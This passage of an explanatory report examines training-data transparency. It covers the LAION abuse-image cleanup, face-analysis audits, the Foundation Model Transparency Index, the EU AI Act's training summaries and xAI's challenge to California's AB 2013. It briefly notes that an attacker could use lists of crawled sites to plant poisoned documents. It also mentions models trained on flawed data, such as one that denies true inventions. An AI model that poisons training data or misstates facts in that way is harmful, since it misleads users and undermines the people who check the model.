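The withdrawal did not remove existing copies. After the cleaned version came out, yjernite, a Hugging Face employee, flagged in *Legal issue(s)* what appeared to be a copy of the original index on the company's site. Models trained on the data were still in circulation. Stanford had recommended that people stop distributing them where feasible, and Runway, a company that had worked with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Many people already had an older Stable Diffusion model on their own computers, and Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre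 told O'Brien and Hadero that it couldn't be taken back.

Access to the data clearly led to changes in the dataset, but outsiders learned much less from it about how image generators behave. The Stanford group thought the illegal images were probably helping models produce abusive pictures. Anti-abuse researchers had assumed that the models combined what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. That could still account for much of the problem. Measuring how much the illegal images contributed would require training a model without them.

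Companies can run the same kind of search privately before training. Amazon scanned the data for its models in 2025, flagged 1,098,047 items and removed them. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 as child sexual abuse material and judged the other 99.6% to be false alarms. Removing this material before training is better than finding it afterwards. But in January 2026, child-safety officials said Amazon hadn't told them where the material came from, which could make it harder to find the perpetrators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Outsiders also can't check what the scan missed.

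### Public tests of face-analysis products

Outsiders can sometimes get a product fixed without seeing its training data. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They named the companies, which included Microsoft, and reported error rates separately by skin colour and gender.

Raji and Buolamwini retested the products in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Overall error rates had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points at the companies named in the first audit. They also tested products from two companies that the first audit hadn't covered. Amazon's had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women, while Kairos's had rates of 6.60% and 22.50%.

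This is better evidence of a changed outcome than the Hugging Face studies provide, because the researchers measured a fault before and after publishing it. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is of limited use because the first audit did not include them, so their errors may have been falling too. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Microsoft and Amazon both released new versions in response to the audits, which is some evidence that the audits led to the improvements.

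The audits included much the same table that Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to put in a model card. But outsiders ran the tests and publicly compared named companies, and either difference could have put more pressure on those companies than a card they had written themselves.

The earlier audits had tested gender but not age, and the repairs may have been just as narrow. On a set of celebrity photographs, *Saving Face* found that Amazon's new version identified gender correctly 99.75% of the time but age only 58.40% of the time, even with an eight-year margin. Its accuracy on age was 29 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. All the products in that study did worst on age, so the task is probably harder, but that alone doesn't explain such a large gap between groups.

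## What developers disclose by choice and under law

Outsiders tested the face-analysis products without seeing the training data, but nobody could have traced Tülu 3's failures without the fine-tuning examples Ai2 published. Few developers release anything comparable. Since 2023, researchers have been counting what developers disclose, and the European Union and California now require public summaries of training data. What companies publish about the leading chatbots is still far too general for anyone to trace a fault.

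### One hundred indicators

The best-known count of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford and several other universities. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as a language model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain the scoring in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The team writes 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies and nothing for a partial answer.

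In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into building a model, including 20 on data. The others cover the model itself, its release and its use. A company can therefore earn many points for things like a clear usage policy, which is useful to customers but doesn't help anyone work out why the model misbehaves.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
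| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

The average score fell from 58 to 40 partly because the team scored four companies for the first time, and all four scored below the average (DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, xAI 14 and Midjourney 14). Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. The team also rewrote the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, so the fall is less simple than the title of its announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), suggests.

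Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. In 2024, the average company used its report to publish new information relevant to 16.6 indicators. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. The total scores don't show how much of a decline is due to greater secrecy rather than stricter marking or a missing report.

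Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. Rankings within an edition are fairer than totals because every company is scored on the same indicators. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December 2026.

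Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Releasing weights didn't guarantee a high score. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which also release weights, averaged 30. Alibaba's low score is consistent with the experience of the researchers who had to guess what was in the training data for its Qwen models.

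### Forty-one models and their predecessors

The index scores companies, but someone investigating a fault needs information about a particular model. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) therefore applied 24 of the index's indicators to the pretraining of 41 downloadable models or groups of models. They had ChatGPT extract the evidence and suggest scores, then each checked every decision. The second check started from the existing records, so it can't show how often two independent raters would agree.

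| Group | Entries | Average out of 24 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 27 | 5.19 | 1–10 |
| Open-source | 14 | 16.07 | 14–18 |

Part of the gap results from overlap between the grouping and the scoring criteria. Islam and Zaman put models in the open-source group largely because their developers had released training code and data, and several indicators give points for those releases.

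Across 24 pairs of successive releases, the newer models gained 28 disclosures and lost 38. The total score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The score for DeepSeek's models fell from 6 points to 3 over six entries. Qwen 2.5, the main model family in the dispute over random rewards, scored 3.

Meta gave a less detailed breakdown of its training data for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 1. For Llama 1, it named seven sources and gave their shares, such as 67% from Common Crawl and 4.5% from Wikipedia. For Llama 3.1, it gave shares only for four broad categories, including 50% general knowledge and 17% code, though it described how it processed the data in more detail than it had for Llama 2. Outsiders who suspect that a fault in Tülu 3 began in Llama 3.1's pretraining can therefore check the mix of pretraining data only at the level of those four categories.

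A total score can also stay the same while the scores that make it up change. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained points on web crawling, mix of subjects and hardware. It lost points on the amount and supplier of its computing and on the models it was derived from.

Islam and Zaman record a "loss" when the documents for a newer model don't meet a requirement that the older model met, and don't establish that the older description still applies. The developer may not have withdrawn any information. Older models have also had longer to accumulate documentation.

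### Why published data can score zero

All 14 open-source entries earned the points for training code and for describing their data well enough to replicate it. None earned the point for languages, which requires a developer to report the share of every language that makes up at least 1% of the text and how it identified those languages. Olmo 3 scores zero on this point, although Ai2 filtered out documents in languages other than English and published the result.

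The indicators mostly reward written descriptions rather than the release of the corpus itself. Anyone who has the corpus can run language-detection software over it and calculate each language's share. A developer who published the percentages but kept the corpus secret would get the point, even though outsiders couldn't check them.

No entry got the point for reporting overlap between training and test data, either. To get it, a developer must report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes and explain how it measured the overlap. Meta did this for some important tests of Llama 3.1, which wasn't enough to qualify. A zero matters much less for a fully open model than for Llama, because outsiders can search the open model's training data for the test questions themselves.

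No entry got the point for external access to the data, which is the strangest of the zeros because anyone can download the corpus behind Olmo 3. To get the point, a developer must name at least one independent organisation with direct access, and presumably Olmo 3's developer didn't think to name one because everyone had access.

These scores are a poor guide to what a skilled researcher could find out but a better one to what everyone else can, because few people will run language-detection software over six trillion tokens to answer a simple question.

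### The EU's public summary

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of fully open models have to comply too. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what companies have to report:

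- the size of each kind of data, within one of three ranges
- the name of each large public dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its kind
- the websites that the company's own crawlers copied most from, up to the top 10% of domain names (fewer for small companies)
- whether the company used licensed data, other private data or its users' data, with a general description of some of these
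- the models that generated any synthetic training data
- how the company respected website owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content

Companies don't have to give the exact mix of sources or list individual works. The size ranges they report are also wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both Olmo 3 and a model trained on a thousandth as much text.

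Even the clearer rules have been ambiguous. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that companies couldn't tell whether to calculate the top 10% of domains separately for each type of data, such as text or images, or for all types together.

The field on synthetic data is probably the most useful for explaining behaviour, because the owl experiments showed that behaviour can depend on which model wrote the data. Naming public datasets can also help, because outsiders can then download them. If another company fine-tuned a model on Tülu 3's published data, it would probably have to name NuminaMath-TIR, the source of the made-up Python results, which supplies 6.8% of the prompts, but it might not have to name CoCoNot, which trained Tülu 3 to deny true inventions and supplies only 1.2%.

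| What an outsider wants to do | What that takes | What a complete EU summary would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a website's text went into training | A list of the sites used | The sites that supplied the most material |
| Check whether test questions were in the training data | The data, or measurements of overlap | Names of large public datasets |
| Trace a fault to fine-tuning examples | The examples | Names of large public datasets |
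| Find out which model wrote the synthetic data | The model's name and version | The name, if the model is on the market |
| Explain one answer from a chatbot | The settings in force at the time | Nothing, since the summary covers only training |

The Commission expects the summaries to help researchers "critically evaluate" a model's limitations, but it wrote the template mainly so that copyright holders and others could enforce their rights. The Act's preamble describes the summary as comprehensive instead of "technically detailed". A company could fill in every field honestly without giving researchers enough information to explain any of the model's failures.

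### What companies have published so far

For months, most companies published no summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found five summaries in an exhaustive search up to 12 January 2026. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published one. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that companies were delaying because the EU's AI Office could not enforce the rule until August.

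The timing supports that suggestion. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) came out on 7 August, five days after enforcement began. By early December, the tracker on AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness:

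| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Small or publicly funded projects earned most of the best grades, so a large company could probably manage the work the template requires.

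In August, the lab found that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them. Most companies said they used Common Crawl without saying which version. The archive publishes a new snapshot every few weeks, so an outsider who doesn't know the version can't tell which pages to search. Some answers were too vague to be right or wrong, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" certain measures to filter out illegal content. Finding the documents also took a lot of manual work, and OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page, apart from its model documentation.

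A company can do very well by one measure of disclosure and badly by another. IBM scored 95 in the transparency index, the highest score ever, but the lab couldn't find summaries for four of its recent Granite models. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and IBM may have published the same information elsewhere.

The AI Office has begun to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The AI Accountability Lab says the office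 is also investigating the public summaries.

A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office won't check whether a company used any particular work. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it is hard to predict how the office will use its powers.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

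California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system that Californians can use (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The law has no exemption for small companies and covers systems released since 2022.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics that a summary must cover, including who owns the datasets or where they came from, roughly how many data points they contain, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. Developers must also give the dates of collection, explain any cleaning, and say whether they used synthetic data. They also have to describe how the datasets serve the system's purpose, which comes close to explanation. The law contains no penalty, so California would probably enforce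 it through its general law against unfair competition.

OpenAI's summary groups the training data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives around 2018 as the start of collection. Because the summary covers all systems together, outsiders can't use it to compare the data behind GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, or to trace where the goblins in model outputs came from. xAI's summary also names only broad groups, such as public internet data.

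xAI sued anyway, in December 2025. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California answers that the summaries are ordinary factual information about a product. On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He complained of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

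xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, and the constitutional questions will remain open whoever wins it.

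California's two main arguments in court are hard to reconcile. It says that the summaries are too general to expose a trade secret, but also that they help people choose between systems and judge where biases might come from. If every company writes "public internet data", it is plausible that the summaries expose no trade secrets, but not that they help people make those judgements.

### Why developers withhold training data

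xAI's main reason is competition. Training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", it said in the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company calls AB 2013 "a roadmap" for its rivals. California replies that xAI hasn't identified a single secret it would have to publish. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from a policy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's writing and personal data as its own secret.

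The argument that disclosure helps competitors is much stronger for some details than for others. Ai2 trained many tiny models to find a good mix of data for Olmo 3, and a rival could save that expense by copying the result, whereas learning that xAI uses web pages would save a rival nothing. The exact mix and the training examples are also what outsiders need most to explain a failure, so a summary general enough to keep them secret leaves out most of the explanation.

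Copyright is a more awkward reason to give in public for withholding details of training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and a detailed list of sources could help others to sue. But European lawmakers wanted the summaries for this purpose. Lawsuits can force some disclosure, but even that may be incomplete. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta had identified nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and that the judge found it hard to believe there were no others.

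A developer could reasonably cite security as a reason for not disclosing its training data, though security isn't among the reported arguments in the xAI case. An attacker might use a list of crawled websites to choose where to plant poisoned documents. Releasing a whole corpus can also spread private information or, as happened with LAION, links to illegal images.

Those are good reasons not to give everyone the raw data, but weaker reasons to withhold a summary or refuse access to an independent auditor. Secrecy also has risks. Thiel could find the illegal images only because LAION's index was open. In MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of researchers and organisations supporting California similarly warns that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and contamination. The group goes too far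 in saying that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data, because Murray and colleagues found many faults in closed models just by sending them prompts.

### Scores and understanding

All these surveys count disclosures. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that their scores don't directly measure how useful the documentation is or whether anyone could reproduce the model. The AI Accountability Lab grades usefulness, but Blankvoort and colleagues define it by how accessible and understandable a summary is, and they grade it themselves using 242 metrics. They didn't test what illustrators or auditors could do with the summaries.

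Such a test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could take a model with known faults, give its summary to half of a group of auditors, and count how many faults each half predicted or explained. Until someone runs this test, a high score means only that a company has answered more questions. xAI tied for last place in the index, yet Willison worked out much of why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions. IBM came first, but the index contains no evidence that outsiders are better at explaining its models' mistakes.
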